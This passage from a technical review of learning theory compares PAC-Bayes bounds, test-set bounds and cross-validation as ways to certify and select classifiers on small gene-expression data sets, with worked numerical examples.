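The total number of features n appears only inside the logarithm. With m = 60 tissues and s = 1 relevant gene, increasing n from 5,000 genes to 50,000 raises s·ln(m√n/s) by 14%, while increasing s from one to ten raises it about sevenfold. The settings of λ and τ do not depend on s, so the method adapts to the number of relevant genes without requiring that number in advance.

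Felix Abramovich and Vadim Grinshtein proved in 2018 that under the low-noise condition no method can achieve a worst-case rate better than s·ln(en/s)/m. When the labels contain no noise, Mai's rate matches this limit as long as m is at most e√n, which is 192 samples for 5,000 genes.

### What the theorem assumes

The low-noise condition requires that, for every classifier h in the class, the probability that exactly one of h and the best classifier in the class errs is at most a constant C times h's excess risk, R(h) − R*. So a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one must also agree with it on almost all examples. The condition fails if the class contains an equally accurate classifier whose predictions are very different, which is quite possible with thousands of correlated genes.

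The theorem also treats the average length of the feature vectors as a constant, but with standardised genes it grows with the number of features, n. It is about √n, or 71 for 5,000 genes.

Even with unlimited data, the limits never fall below 2R* or 2.5R*, which is 20% or 25% if the best linear classifier errs on 10% of tissues. The extra factor arises because the proof makes another assumption, that the best classifier's hinge loss is exactly twice its number of training errors. This is true if all its scores are +1 or −1, but a linear classifier's scores can take any value.

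The constants are also large. In the noiseless case, the proof gives a complexity term of 15·s·ln(C₁m√n/s)/m, where C₁ limits the sum of the absolute weights. With C₁ = 10, n = 5,000 genes, m = 60 tissues and s = 1 relevant gene, this term is 2.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. It falls below 0.1 only with more than 2,100 tissues. It would make no sense to use the inequality to certify or rank classifiers in a small study, and Mai does not propose doing so. Mai recommends setting λ and τ by cross-validation in practice and presents the theoretical values as a guide to their size.

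### Simulations and prostate tissue

In the experiments, Mai set both λ and τ to 1 instead of tuning them. For 200 examples and 1,000 features, the values in the first theorem are λ = 49 and τ = 0.00016. With τ = 1, half of the weights under the prior exceed 0.44 in absolute value, so it hardly favours sparse classifiers. The simulations therefore test the hinge loss and the general form of the method more than the sparsity-favouring prior in the theorem.

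Mai compared the method with the logistic lasso, a logistic regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. The penalty was chosen by ten-fold cross-validation. Mai drew weight vectors from the posterior using Langevin Monte Carlo, which moves step by step towards higher probability while adding random noise. A "corrected" version rejects some steps so that the draws follow the intended distribution more closely. The table shows average error rates over 100 repetitions for six of the 24 simulated settings.

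| Examples | Features | Relevant features | Labels flipped | Hinge, Langevin | Hinge, corrected | Logistic lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 10 | none | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 11.1% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 100 | none | 1.3% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10.8% | 12.2% | 21.8% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 10 | none | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 12.7% |

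The hinge-loss method had the lowest error in every setting, but the paper does not state whether these errors were on new examples, and some of the rates are too low for that. With 100 relevant features among 1,000, a classifier with 1.3% error on new examples would have to identify most of the 100. Listing them takes about 400 bits, and 200 training labels supply at most 200 bits. So these results are not good evidence about accuracy on new data. The two samplers should draw from the same posterior, but their error rates differ by a factor of two when no labels are flipped. The uncorrected sampler started from the lasso's solution and the corrected one from zero, which may explain part of the difference.

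The real-data comparison is more reliable because it used held-out tissues. The data set has 52 prostate tumours and 50 normal samples, with 6,033 genes. In each of 100 random splits, the methods trained on 71 samples and classified the other 31. The hinge-loss method averaged 9.6% errors with either sampler, compared with 9.7% for a Bayesian logistic regression with the same prior and 9.8% for the lasso. The largest difference is less than a tenth of one tissue per 31-sample test set. The method designed with PAC-Bayes theory therefore did about as well as the standard one on this small-sample, high-dimensional data set.

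### Other losses and network architectures

Mai (2024), in *Misclassification excess risk bounds for PAC-Bayesian classification via convexified loss*, removes the unwanted factor in front of R*. Averaged over samples, the excess risk of the hinge-loss posterior with the same prior satisfies

R(Q) − R* ≤ C·s·ln(n/s)/m.

The same limit holds for the single classifier whose weights are the posterior averages, so a user need not draw a random rule for each prediction. The proof bounds the excess hinge loss and converts that bound into one on excess errors, using a 2006 result by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. The general theorem also covers other convex losses, such as the logistic loss, if they are bounded and do not change too abruptly with the weights.

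In exchange, the theorem needs stronger conditions. The probability of a tumour given the gene measurements must never be close to one half, though it may equal one half exactly. The average loss must also rise at least in proportion to the squared distance from the best weights. This second condition fails if two genes have identical measurements, because moving weight from one to the other changes the distance without changing any predictions. Genes that rise and fall together come close to violating it and make the constant C very large.

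The paper also shows how such an analysis can guide the choice of prior. It derives a rate of n·ln(m)/m for a Gaussian prior, which is useless when there are more features than examples (n > m), and a rate of s·ln(n/s)/m for the Student prior. Both rates are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that the Gaussian prior leads to worse predictions. The margin bound for support vector machines also uses a Gaussian prior, but it does not depend directly on n because it keeps the posterior as wide as the prior.

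Mai (2024), in *Misclassification bounds for PAC-Bayesian sparse deep learning*, extends the approach to neural networks and comes closer to model selection. Its "spike-and-slab" prior sets most of a network's weights to exactly zero and draws the remaining S uniformly from a fixed interval. Each combination of depth, width and S is a separate model with its own prior probability p, which falls by more than half with every additional layer. The procedure picks the model with the lowest value of

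average hinge loss + (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/p))/λ.

Mai proves that, up to constants, the selected network does as well as the theory guarantees for the best combination, without anyone having to specify the right size in advance. As in the 2023 theorem, the limit starts from a multiple of R*. The quantity to minimise looks like an empirical bound, and a researcher who knows λ can compute it, but the theorem sets λ to 2m/(3C+2), where C is the unknown constant in the low-noise condition. With C = 1, one unit of hinge loss on one example counts as much as 0.4 nats of divergence, and with C = 5 it counts as much as 0.12. The choice between a small network and a large one therefore depends heavily on λ, and here too the paper recommends cross-validation. Neither of the 2024 papers includes experiments.

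### Comparing two classifiers directly

The low-noise condition leads to faster rates because the proofs bound the difference in risk between a classifier and the best one. When two classifiers agree on most examples, the sample gives a more precise estimate of this difference than of either risk.

Suppose two rules, both fixed in advance, err on 12 and 18 of 60 tissues. Their estimated risks are 0.20 and 0.30, with standard errors of 0.052 and 0.059. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.079, so it could easily be due to chance. But if the second rule errs on the same 12 tissues as the first and on six others, the shared errors cancel, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.039. If the two rules were equally accurate, the chance that the first would be right on all six tissues where they disagree is 1 in 64.

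The benefit depends on how many errors the rules share. If they shared only three, they would disagree about 24 tissues, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.081.

Catoni's relative bounds apply this idea to posteriors. Fix a reference classifier and a number t between 0 and 1. Let b be the number of training examples that only the reference gets wrong, and a the number that only the candidate gets wrong, both averaged over the posterior Q. One of the inequalities implies that, with probability at least 1−δ, Q has a lower risk than the reference whenever

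b·ln(1+t) + a·ln(1−t) > KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ).

Examples that both get right or both get wrong do not appear. The divergence is zero for the two fixed rules above. With t close to 1, the six disagreements contribute 4.2 nats, more than the 3.0 needed for 95% confidence.

Relative bounds also improve the oracle inequalities. In the example with 1,000 training examples, a dimension of 10 and a best risk of 0.2, they lower the limit on the average risk from 0.37 to 0.29 if the labels are wrong at random 20% of the time.

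### Selection by effective temperature

This lower limit requires a value of λ that depends on the noise, which is unknown in practice. Catoni therefore developed ways to choose the posterior from the data, including one that uses the posterior's "effective temperature".

We can reweight the prior P by multiplying the weight of each rule h by e^(−β·R(h)), where R(h) is the rule's true risk and β corresponds to inverse temperature in statistical mechanics. At β = 0 the distribution is the prior, and as β grows it concentrates on the best rules, so its average risk falls. Any posterior with an average risk between these extremes has the same average risk as this distribution at some β. The posterior's effective temperature is 1/β, which is lower when its true risk is lower.

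Suppose that 50 of 5,000 one-gene rules have a risk of 0.2, the others have a risk of 0.5, and the prior is uniform. A posterior with half of its weight on the good rules has an average risk of 0.35, which corresponds to β = 15. Raising that weight to 90% lowers the average risk to 0.23, which corresponds to β = 23.

The temperature depends on the true risks, which are unknown, so it cannot be computed directly. Catoni shows how to estimate it from the sample and proves that the resulting selection method attains the best possible rate even when the noise and the dimension are unknown. A second method compares the posteriors with each other instead of with a reweighted prior. It has a slightly stronger guarantee but a more complicated algorithm. Catoni also adds a step for choosing among several families of classifiers, which reduces the penalty for including many families that fit the data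 badly.

### The scheme on small samples

In the monograph, Catoni advises readers to try the simplest bounds first, because the more sophisticated ones have looser constants and usually gain only in large samples. Whether a sample is small depends on the ratio of examples to parameters, and Catoni expects small samples to be common in work with images, speech or DNA. For such samples, local and relative bounds "are not expected to be of great help".

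A local bound measures the posterior's divergence from the reweighted prior instead of from P, which removes much of the penalty for finding the good rules. In the simplest form, the posterior weights each rule by e^(−β·r(h)). The KL term then disappears, and the bound multiplies the average training error by 1/(1 − 2β/m). At β = 20, this factor is 1.04 with 1,000 examples and 3 with 60.

Relative bounds have a similar problem when the classifier is chosen from a long list. In the opening example, 20 of the 60 tissues are healthy, so a reference rule that always guesses "tumour" makes 20 errors. Picking one of 5,000 one-gene rules adds 8.5 nats, which brings the required total to 11.5. Each disagreement contributes at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the selected rule must correct at least 17 of the reference's 20 errors and add none of its own. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound for such a rule also becomes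 informative only when the rule makes three errors or fewer. Comparing the classifiers directly gains nothing here because the reference and a good rule share few errors. It should help more with two good classifiers that fail on the same difficult tissues, but if both come from long lists, the penalty for selecting them also increases.

The selection experiments with support vector machines, set covering machines and bacterial genomes bounded each classifier's risk separately, so they do not test Catoni's scheme. A useful test would compare the classifiers the scheme selects with those selected by cross-validation on data sets with 50 to 100 samples. Without such a comparison, the scheme's optimal rates give little reason to expect it to choose well among classifiers trained on 60 tissues.

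## The case for held-out data: how tight a bound can be with 30 to 60 examples

A test-set bound uses the number of errors on held-out tissues to give an upper limit on the classifier's true error rate that holds with high probability. It needs no prior or divergence term, because the researcher fixes the classifier before looking at those tissues. PAC-Bayes bounds let the researcher train on every tissue, so they should compare best with test-set bounds when samples are small.

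### Two test-set bounds

Suppose a classifier makes k errors on t held-out examples. The binomial-tail bound is the largest risk p at which a result this good still has a probability of at least δ:

largest p such that Σ C(t,i)·pⁱ·(1−p)^(t−i) ≥ δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

For one error on 18 held-out examples and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the risk is 0.20. If the risk were higher than that, fewer than one in ten samples of 18 examples would contain one error or none.

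The Chernoff bound replaces the exact sum with a simpler quantity that is never smaller, e^(−t·kl(k/t||p)). The bound is then the largest p that satisfies

kl(k/t||p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/t.

In the same example, the Chernoff bound is 0.24. At a risk of 0.20, the chance of at most one error is 0.10, but the Chernoff formula gives 0.22, so p must be higher for the formula to give 0.10. The two bounds are equal only when there are no errors, in which case both are 0.12.

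Langford calls the binomial-tail bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because for any classifier with a large enough risk, the bound fails in a share δ of samples. His tutorial favours it over the common practice of reporting the average error plus or minus two standard errors. For one error on 18 examples, the two-standard-error interval has an upper limit of 0.17, while the binomial-tail bound at the matching δ of 0.025 is 0.27. With no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the classifier were certain to be perfect.

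Test-set bounds can be informative at the sample sizes of gene-expression studies. If the researchers in the opening example train on 40 tissues and the classifier errs on 2 of the other 20, the binomial tail limits its risk to 0.28 with 95% confidence, below the one-third error rate of always guessing "tumour". The PAC-Bayes-kl bound for the same error rate on all 60 tissues was 0.36 and covered only the Gibbs classifier. On the lung data of Shah and colleagues, no conjunction that used a gene could have had an informative PAC-Bayes bound, but one error on 18 held-out tissues would give a test-set bound of 0.24, just under the constant guess's error rate of 0.25.

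These figures assume that researchers test only one classifier on the held-out tissues. If they use the tissues to pick the best of 100 candidates, they need a union-bound correction, which raises the error bound for one mistake in 18 from 0.20 to 0.41. PAC-Bayes bounds don't need this correction when the candidates share a prior.

### Langford's comparison

Langford compared the Gaussian margin bound for support vector machines (SVMs) with the binomial tail test-set bound on eight UCI data sets of 145 to 1,428 examples, with δ = 0.01. He trained each SVM on 70% of the examples, computed the margin bound from those same examples, and computed the test-set bound from the other 30%.

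Langford points out that this comparison is unfair to the margin bound, because a good training-set bound would make the split unnecessary. He therefore also computed the margin bound for SVMs trained on all the data. It improved somewhat but was "still not competitive with the test set bounds", even though the smallest data set would have had only about 44 test examples. The comparison also favoured the margin bound in one way, because the bound covered the random classifier and would have to be doubled to cover the SVM itself.

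Training-set bounds did better in another of the tutorial's experiments, in which Langford compared two bounds for decision trees: an Occam's razor bound on all the data and a test-set bound on a 20% held-out share. The Occam's razor bound was sometimes tighter on the smaller data sets. Langford expected training-set bounds to compare better as samples shrink, and cited earlier work that had observed this. A result for 145 examples therefore may not hold for 30 or 60.

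### One theorem with a free function

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) examines how tight a bound can be with 30 and 60 examples. It can treat many PAC-Bayes bounds together because they follow from one generic theorem, which first appeared in Germain and colleagues' 2009 paper on linear classifiers.

The theorem leaves open how to measure the gap between empirical and true risk. It allows any convex function Δ(q,p), as long as the user chooses Δ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1−δ, every posterior Q satisfies

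Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(I_Δ(m)/δ)) / m.

The proof is the one given earlier for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, with Δ in place of kl. I_Δ(m) comes from the last step of the proof. It is the expected value of e^(m·Δ(k/m,p)), maximised over p, where k is the random number of errors that a single rule with true risk p makes on m examples. A Δ that grows quickly as the true risk moves away from the empirical risk would give a tighter bound, but it also makes I_Δ(m) larger, which loosens the bound.

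Setting Δ to kl gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The factor this choice contributes inside the logarithm is at most 2√m, which Maurer showed by approximating factorials. For 30 examples, 2√m is 11.0, while the exact factor, a sum of 31 terms, is about 7.6. Using the exact factor slightly reduces its contribution to the right-hand side, from 0.080 to 0.067.

Catoni's bounds come from a family of functions with a parameter β > 0:

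Δ(q,p) = −ln(1 − p + p·e^(−β)) − βq.

For a rule with risk p, the expected value of e^(−βk) is (1 − p + p·e^(−β))^m, which exactly cancels the first part of Δ. The charge is therefore 1 and its logarithm is zero. Solving for the risk gives

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β·r(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

The log-loss bound that linked PAC-Bayes to the marginal likelihood is a rescaled case of this formula. For a fixed β, the formula ranks candidates that share a prior by β times their number of training errors plus their KL divergence, so one training error counts as much as β nats of divergence. The cross-validated algorithm for linear classifiers in the 2009 paper minimised the same sum, with its constant C in place of β.

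Much depends on β. Take a posterior with an empirical risk of 0.05 and a divergence of 2 nats, on 30 examples with δ = 0.1, which is one of the cases that Foong and colleagues studied. The bounds are:

| Bound | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|
| Catoni, β = 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Catoni, β = 1 | 0.28 |
| Catoni, β = 1.84 | 0.25 |
| Catoni, β = 3 | 0.27 |
| Catoni, β = 5 | 0.33 |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 0.32 |

Any β between about 0.8 and 4.6 would have given a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes-kl. But the user has to choose β in advance, and the best value depends on an empirical risk and a divergence that are not yet known.

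### The limit on every choice of Δ

Could some other convex function do better than 0.25 in this example? Foong and colleagues proved that none can. For a fixed data set, prior and posterior, no Δ gives a lower bound than the best member of Catoni's family. They also used a result from the 2009 paper to identify that best value. It equals the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its logarithmic term, which is the largest p that satisfies

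kl(r(Q)||p) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The argument rests on the fact that a convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes. Each tangent plane puts a minimum on the charge I_Δ(m), because the expected value of an exponential of k is known exactly for the binomial distribution. Combining these minimums, Foong and colleagues show that for every q and p

Δ(q,p) ≤ kl(q||p) + ln(I_Δ(m))/m.

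So Δ can exceed kl by at most the term it adds to the other side of the theorem's inequality. Any risk p that satisfies the kl inequality without the logarithmic term therefore also satisfies the theorem's inequality for Δ, so the bound from Δ cannot rule it out.

The limit of 0.25 is not a proven guarantee, because it uses the best β for this particular sample, and choosing β from the data requires a union bound. If the user allows only β = 1, 2, 3 or 4, the union bound adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats, and the lowest of the four bounds is 0.29. That is still better than the 0.32 of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, whose logarithmic term is 2.4 nats at this sample size. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all values of the parameter at once, but it brings back a logarithmic term equal to the exact value of the one in the kl bound.

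In practice Δ must be fixed before the sample is drawn, so Foong and colleagues also considered the bound's average over random samples. No Δ can give a tighter bound than the formula without the logarithm on any single sample, so none can on average. They call this formula the conjectured PAC-Bayes-kl bound because nobody has proved it valid. It omits the term ln(2√m)/m, which is 0.080 for 30 examples and 0.046 for 60.

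A single Catoni bound may be much looser than this limit when samples differ a lot. In an example from the paper with 30 examples, the empirical risk is always one half and the divergence is 1 or 100 nats with equal probability. The best fixed β gives an average bound of 0.94, while the PAC-Bayes-kl bound averages 0.89 by the paper's formula, though the paper reports 0.84. Foong and colleagues also trained a small neural network to represent Δ, and the resulting bound came close to the conjectured one in several cases with random samples, which suggests that a suitable Δ may exist.

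### When the posterior equals the prior

If Q equals P, the sample did not influence the classifier, so all m examples are effectively held-out data. A perfect PAC-Bayes bound would then be as low as the binomial tail bound. But when the divergence is zero, the conjectured bound equals the Chernoff test-set bound. No choice of Δ gives a tighter bound than the conjectured one, so the generic theorem can at best match the Chernoff bound and cannot reproduce the binomial tail bound.

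Langford's Occam's razor bound for a countable list of rules does use the exact binomial tail, so it can serve as a yardstick when the posterior picks a single rule from a list. The table compares the exact tail, its Chernoff version and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound in two cases:

| Evidence | Binomial tail | Chernoff | PAC-Bayes-kl |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule, 1 error on 18 examples, δ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
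| Best of 5,000 one-gene rules, 6 errors on 60 tissues, δ = 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

In the first row, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is nearly twice the binomial tail, even though nothing was learned from the 18 examples. In the second row, the sample is larger and all three bounds include the 8.5 nats for choosing a gene, so the difference matters less.

A PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial tail would need a different proof. Foong and colleagues list finding one as an open problem.

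### An experiment with everything optimised

Foong and colleagues then tested how low the bounds could go if every part of the method were tuned to lower them. They used artificial tasks with a single input, drawing a smooth random curve over the interval from −2 to 2 for each task and labelling points by whether the curve was above or below zero. They kept only tasks with roughly balanced classes, so that guessing would be wrong half the time. Each task had 30 labelled examples in one version of the experiment and 60 in the other.

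The learners were neural networks that take a whole data set as input and output a Gaussian distribution over linear classifiers. For each PAC-Bayes bound, Foong and colleagues trained such a network on 80,000 tasks to minimise the average bound. In the same training, they also tuned the prior and, where the bound had one, the parameter β or the function Δ. The prior could depend on 0% to 80% of each data set, and they computed the bound on the rest. For the test-set bounds, they trained a network to minimise the error on the held-out part.

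They then computed the bounds on 1,024 new tasks with δ = 0.1, after further adjusting each PAC-Bayes posterior to its own data set. They estimated each classifier's true risk from 300 extra points per task.

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound, the bound with a learned Δ and the conjectured bound were nearly identical, so a better Δ could hardly tighten the bound on these tasks. With 40% of the examples used for the prior, the Catoni and learned-Δ bounds were slightly lower than the best Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, was the lowest.

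This was close to a best case for PAC-Bayes. Someone with a single gene-expression study has no collection of 80,000 similar tasks for tuning a prior and β, so they would probably have to use the PAC-Bayes-kl bound or guess at β. The tasks also had only one input, while gene-expression data has thousands. Foong and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to more realistic data, but it is hard to see why adding thousands of features and removing the tuning would help the PAC-Bayes certificate.

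### The tightest guarantee and the better classifier

The classifier with the tightest guarantee had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifiers at the same 40% split. With 30 examples, it trained on only 12, while the PAC-Bayes classifiers used 12 to form the prior and all 30 to form the posterior.

Holding out more examples can lower a test-set bound even when it makes the classifier worse. With δ = 0.1, a classifier that makes no errors has a bound of 0.12 on 18 held-out examples, 0.17 on 12 and 0.32 on 6. Training on 24 of the 30 examples would usually give a better classifier than training on 12, but its bound could never fall below 0.32. Choosing the split that gives the lowest bound therefore tends to leave too little data for training.

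This reverses the ranking of the two methods for someone who wants an accurate model and doesn't need a certified error bound. Choosing the classifier with the lowest bound would have selected the one with about twice the error rate. The result supports the original argument for PAC-Bayes on small samples, that holding out examples can lose more in accuracy than it gains in certainty.

The experiment is weaker support for using the PAC-Bayes bound as a training objective or to choose models. The PAC-Bayes learner had 30 examples and the other learner had 12, which may explain the whole difference. Foong and colleagues did not include a network trained on all 30 examples to predict new points well, without any bound. Such a network would probably have had a true risk at least as low, since it would not have had to keep its posterior near a prior. The experiment also compared methods by their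 averages over many tasks, and did not test whether the bound can correctly rank several candidates for one task.

Researchers who need both a certificate and a good classifier can train on part of the data, certify the resulting classifier on the rest, and then retrain on everything. The certificate doesn't formally cover the retrained classifier, but with most learning methods the extra examples are more likely to help than to harm. Cross-validation is similar but uses repeated splits.

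### The status of the logarithmic term

Whether the term ln(2√m)/m can be removed has been an open question since Langford's 2002 doctoral thesis. Maurer, whose proof leaves little room to reduce it further, wrote that removing it altogether "would have to follow a completely different path". Some bounds avoid the logarithm by multiplying the KL divergence by a constant above one. For the one-gene colon classifier, whose KL divergence is 11 nats, a constant of 1.25 would already loosen the bound as much as the logarithm does.

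Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, extended the analysis to unbounded losses. They also proved that the logarithm disappears if the bound only has to hold on average over all possible samples. In that setting, kl is the best choice of Δ, and the inequality contains only the divergence divided by m. But a researcher with one sample needs a guarantee that holds with high probability, and Hellström and Guedj stress that the conjectured bound for that case remains unproven.

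*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) covers samples that grow while researchers monitor the results and keeps a logarithm of the same size. In July 2025, *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* still described removing this logarithmic term as an open question.

A proof that the logarithm can be removed would help with certification. In the opening example, with 6 errors on 60 tissues and 5 nats of divergence, the bound would fall from 0.36 to 0.32, which is just low enough to be informative. Model selection would hardly change, because the logarithm is the same for every candidate. A posterior with 3 errors has the same bound as this one when its divergence is 10.9 nats, and without the logarithm that figure would be 10.3. Catoni's bound at a fixed β has no logarithm, and its ranking of candidates does not depend on δ either.

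### Newer bounds at this sample size

Some recent bounds use a betting argument. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly on whether a classifier will err, at odds that would be fair if its risk were p. If p is the true risk, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever holding more than 1/δ dollars is at most δ. So if some betting strategy would have brought the gambler above 1/δ dollars on the observed errors, p is implausible and the bound can exclude it. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to recover many known PAC-Bayes inequalities from a single one.

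Betting is likely to tighten the bound only slightly at 30 or 60 examples when each prediction is scored as right or wrong. For a single rule that makes k errors on m examples, the logarithm of the best fixed strategy's winnings is at most m·kl(k/m||p), the same quantity that the PAC-Bayes-kl proof uses. Betting is more useful for graded losses, where it can exploit low variance.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with a smaller quantity. It is roughly the square root of KL(Q||P) times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of classifiers under Q and P. This distance is at most one, so the new quantity grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence that appears in older bounds. It is much smaller when Q agrees with P almost everywhere but moves a little weight to classifiers that are very unlikely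 under P.

Gene selection is the opposite case. A posterior concentrated on one of 5,000 rules has a total variation distance of 0.9998 from a uniform prior. For the Gaussian margin bound with μ = 5, the distance is 0.99. The new quantity has almost no advantage in either case.

Its constants are also too large for small samples. The explicit bound on the gap between true and empirical risk includes the term

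(2 + √ln(2√m/δ)) / √m,

which remains even if Q equals P. At δ = 0.1 it is 0.76 for 30 examples and 0.55 for 60, and it falls below 0.1 only with more than 2,000. Kuzborskij and colleagues present the result as a first step towards the best possible rates, and it should be read that way.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derived new closed formulas from Maurer's version of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. If K is the right-hand side of that bound, one of the formulas is

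R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + K + √(2·r(Q)·K).

Such formulas are convenient for training neural networks by gradient descent, and the paper reports the first informative bounds for networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. But they approximate the numerical inversion from above, so they are never lower than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. In the opening example, the inversion gives 0.36, this formula gives 0.47 and the paper's other new formula gives 0.50. An older square-root approximation of the same bound gives 0.40. With 60 tissues there is no reason to use any of them, since a computer inverts kl almost instantly.

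There is also a more basic limit on how far better mathematics can tighten these bounds. Langford constructed a problem in which each rule uses one feature and the features err independently. The rule with the fewest training errors then has a risk at or above its Occam's razor bound with probability at least δ − δ², which is almost the full failure rate the bound allows. So if 5,000 genes behave this way, no bound based on the same information can go much below the 0.35 in the table above.

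If all 5,000 rules were copies of one rule, the binomial tail would apply directly to the training data, and 6 errors on 60 tissues would give a bound of 0.19. Real genes are somewhere between independent and identical. To be tighter when genes are correlated, a bound would have to use information about how they vary together, which neither the choice of Δ nor the logarithmic term provides.

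## Whether cross-validation is more reliable on small samples

Most researchers with 60 tissues would choose among classifiers by cross-validation, which uses every tissue for both training and testing and needs no prior. In the 2006 experiment with support vector machines, ten-fold cross-validation matched or beat the margin bound on all four data sets, but the smallest of them had 569 examples. With 50 or 60 examples, cross-validation can mislead because its error estimates are noisy and the lowest of many estimates is usually too low. It can also mislead when researchers choose genes before splitting the data, because the test tissues then influence the training.

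### k-fold, leave-one-out and nested cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples at random into k groups, called folds. The algorithm trains a classifier on all the folds but one, uses it to predict the labels in the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. Each example then has one prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it, and the error estimate is the share of wrong predictions. With 60 tissues and ten folds, each classifier is trained on 54 tissues. Leave-one-out cross-validation puts a single example in each fold, so it trains 60 classifiers on 59 tissues each.

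Both estimates are nearly unbiased. Averaged over many samples, they equal the risk of a classifier trained on 54 or 59 tissues, which is usually slightly higher than the risk of the final classifier trained on all 60.

Nested cross-validation separates choosing a model from judging it. For example, each round of an outer loop sets aside 12 of the 60 tissues, and an inner cross-validation on the other 48 compares the candidates. The winner then trains on all 48 and predicts the 12. After five rounds, every tissue has a prediction from a classifier that was chosen without it. Because the rounds may pick different candidates, the result estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the choice of model, rather than the error of one particular classifier.

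### Noise with 50 to 100 examples

Dougherty (2001), in *Small Sample Issues for Microarray-Based Classification*, starts with a single held-out set. With t test examples, the mean squared error of the estimated error rate is at most 1/(4t). Lowering the corresponding bound on the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 25 test examples, which would leave only 35 of 60 tissues for training.

The guarantees for leave-one-out are much weaker. Dougherty considers histogram rules, which divide the feature range into cells and predict the majority label in each. Even after a simplification that favours leave-one-out, the limit on the standard deviation is about 0.5 for 50 examples and 0.43 for 100. Dougherty calls these limits "essentially useless". However, they are worst-case limits, so, like a loose PAC-Bayes bound, they do not show that the method usually performs badly.

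But Dougherty also shows that, for any set of cells, there is some distribution for which the typical error of leave-one-out is at least 0.22 with 50 examples and 0.18 with 100. To see how such errors can arise, suppose 25 of 50 tissues are tumours, and a rule ignores the genes and always predicts the more common label in its training data. Leaving out a tumour leaves 24 tumours and 25 healthy tissues, so the rule wrongly predicts "healthy", and it likewise predicts "tumour" for every healthy tissue left out. The leave-one-out estimate of the error is therefore 100%, although the rule would be wrong only half the time in a balanced population.

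Ordinary cases are less extreme. If the 60 predictions were independent and the true error were 20%, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.05. But the training sets overlap, so the folds are not independent experiments. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives an effective number of folds,

K / (1 + (K−1)ρ),

where K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation between the amounts by which the folds misjudge their classifiers' true risks. At ρ = 0.3, ten folds are worth only 2.7 independent ones. A researcher cannot simply read the uncertainty off the results either, because Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation exists.

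Repeating cross-validation with new random folds helps. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found substantial gains from doing so in simulated regression, tissue image classification and language tasks, though some algorithms benefited much more than others. Cross-validation also outperformed a single held-out set in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026), giving the more accurate estimate of test performance in all 24 comparisons on medical images, with the largest advantage in small samples.

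The best number of folds is less certain. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2025) concludes that it depends on the data and the model. For fewer than 100 independent cases, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends repeated five-fold cross-validation with the same class proportions in every fold. It reports that leave-one-out has a small advantage over ten folds for stable algorithms and a disadvantage for unstable ones. Repetition reduces the noise from randomly dividing the cases into folds, but not the noise from having these 60 patients rather than another 60.

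### The winner's score

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true error of 0.25, and cross-validation scores each on 50 examples. If we treat the predictions as independent, each candidate makes 12.5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Let F(j) be the probability that one candidate makes j errors or fewer. If the candidates are also independent of each other, all 20 make more than j errors with probability (1−F(j))²⁰. The sum of these probabilities over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on is the expected number of errors for the candidate with the fewest errors, which is 7.1.

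The lowest error estimate is therefore expected to be 14%. It would be 18% or lower in 97% of such studies, yet the selected classifier will misclassify 25% of new tissues.

Real candidates share many of their errors, which makes the winner's score less optimistic. If any two candidates share five-eighths of their errors, their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the expected best score is about 17% under a normal approximation. At a correlation of 0.9, they share more than nine-tenths of their errors and the expected best score is about 21%. It reaches 25% only if all 20 are copies of one classifier.

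The optimism does not affect the choice in this example, because all the candidates are equally good, but it matters if someone reports the 14% as the classifier's error rate. The noise that causes the optimism can also lead to the wrong choice when the candidates differ. If one of 20 independent candidates had a true error of 0.20 and the rest stayed at 0.25, picking the lowest score would find the better one only 18% of the time. If its true error were 0.10, that would rise to 79%.

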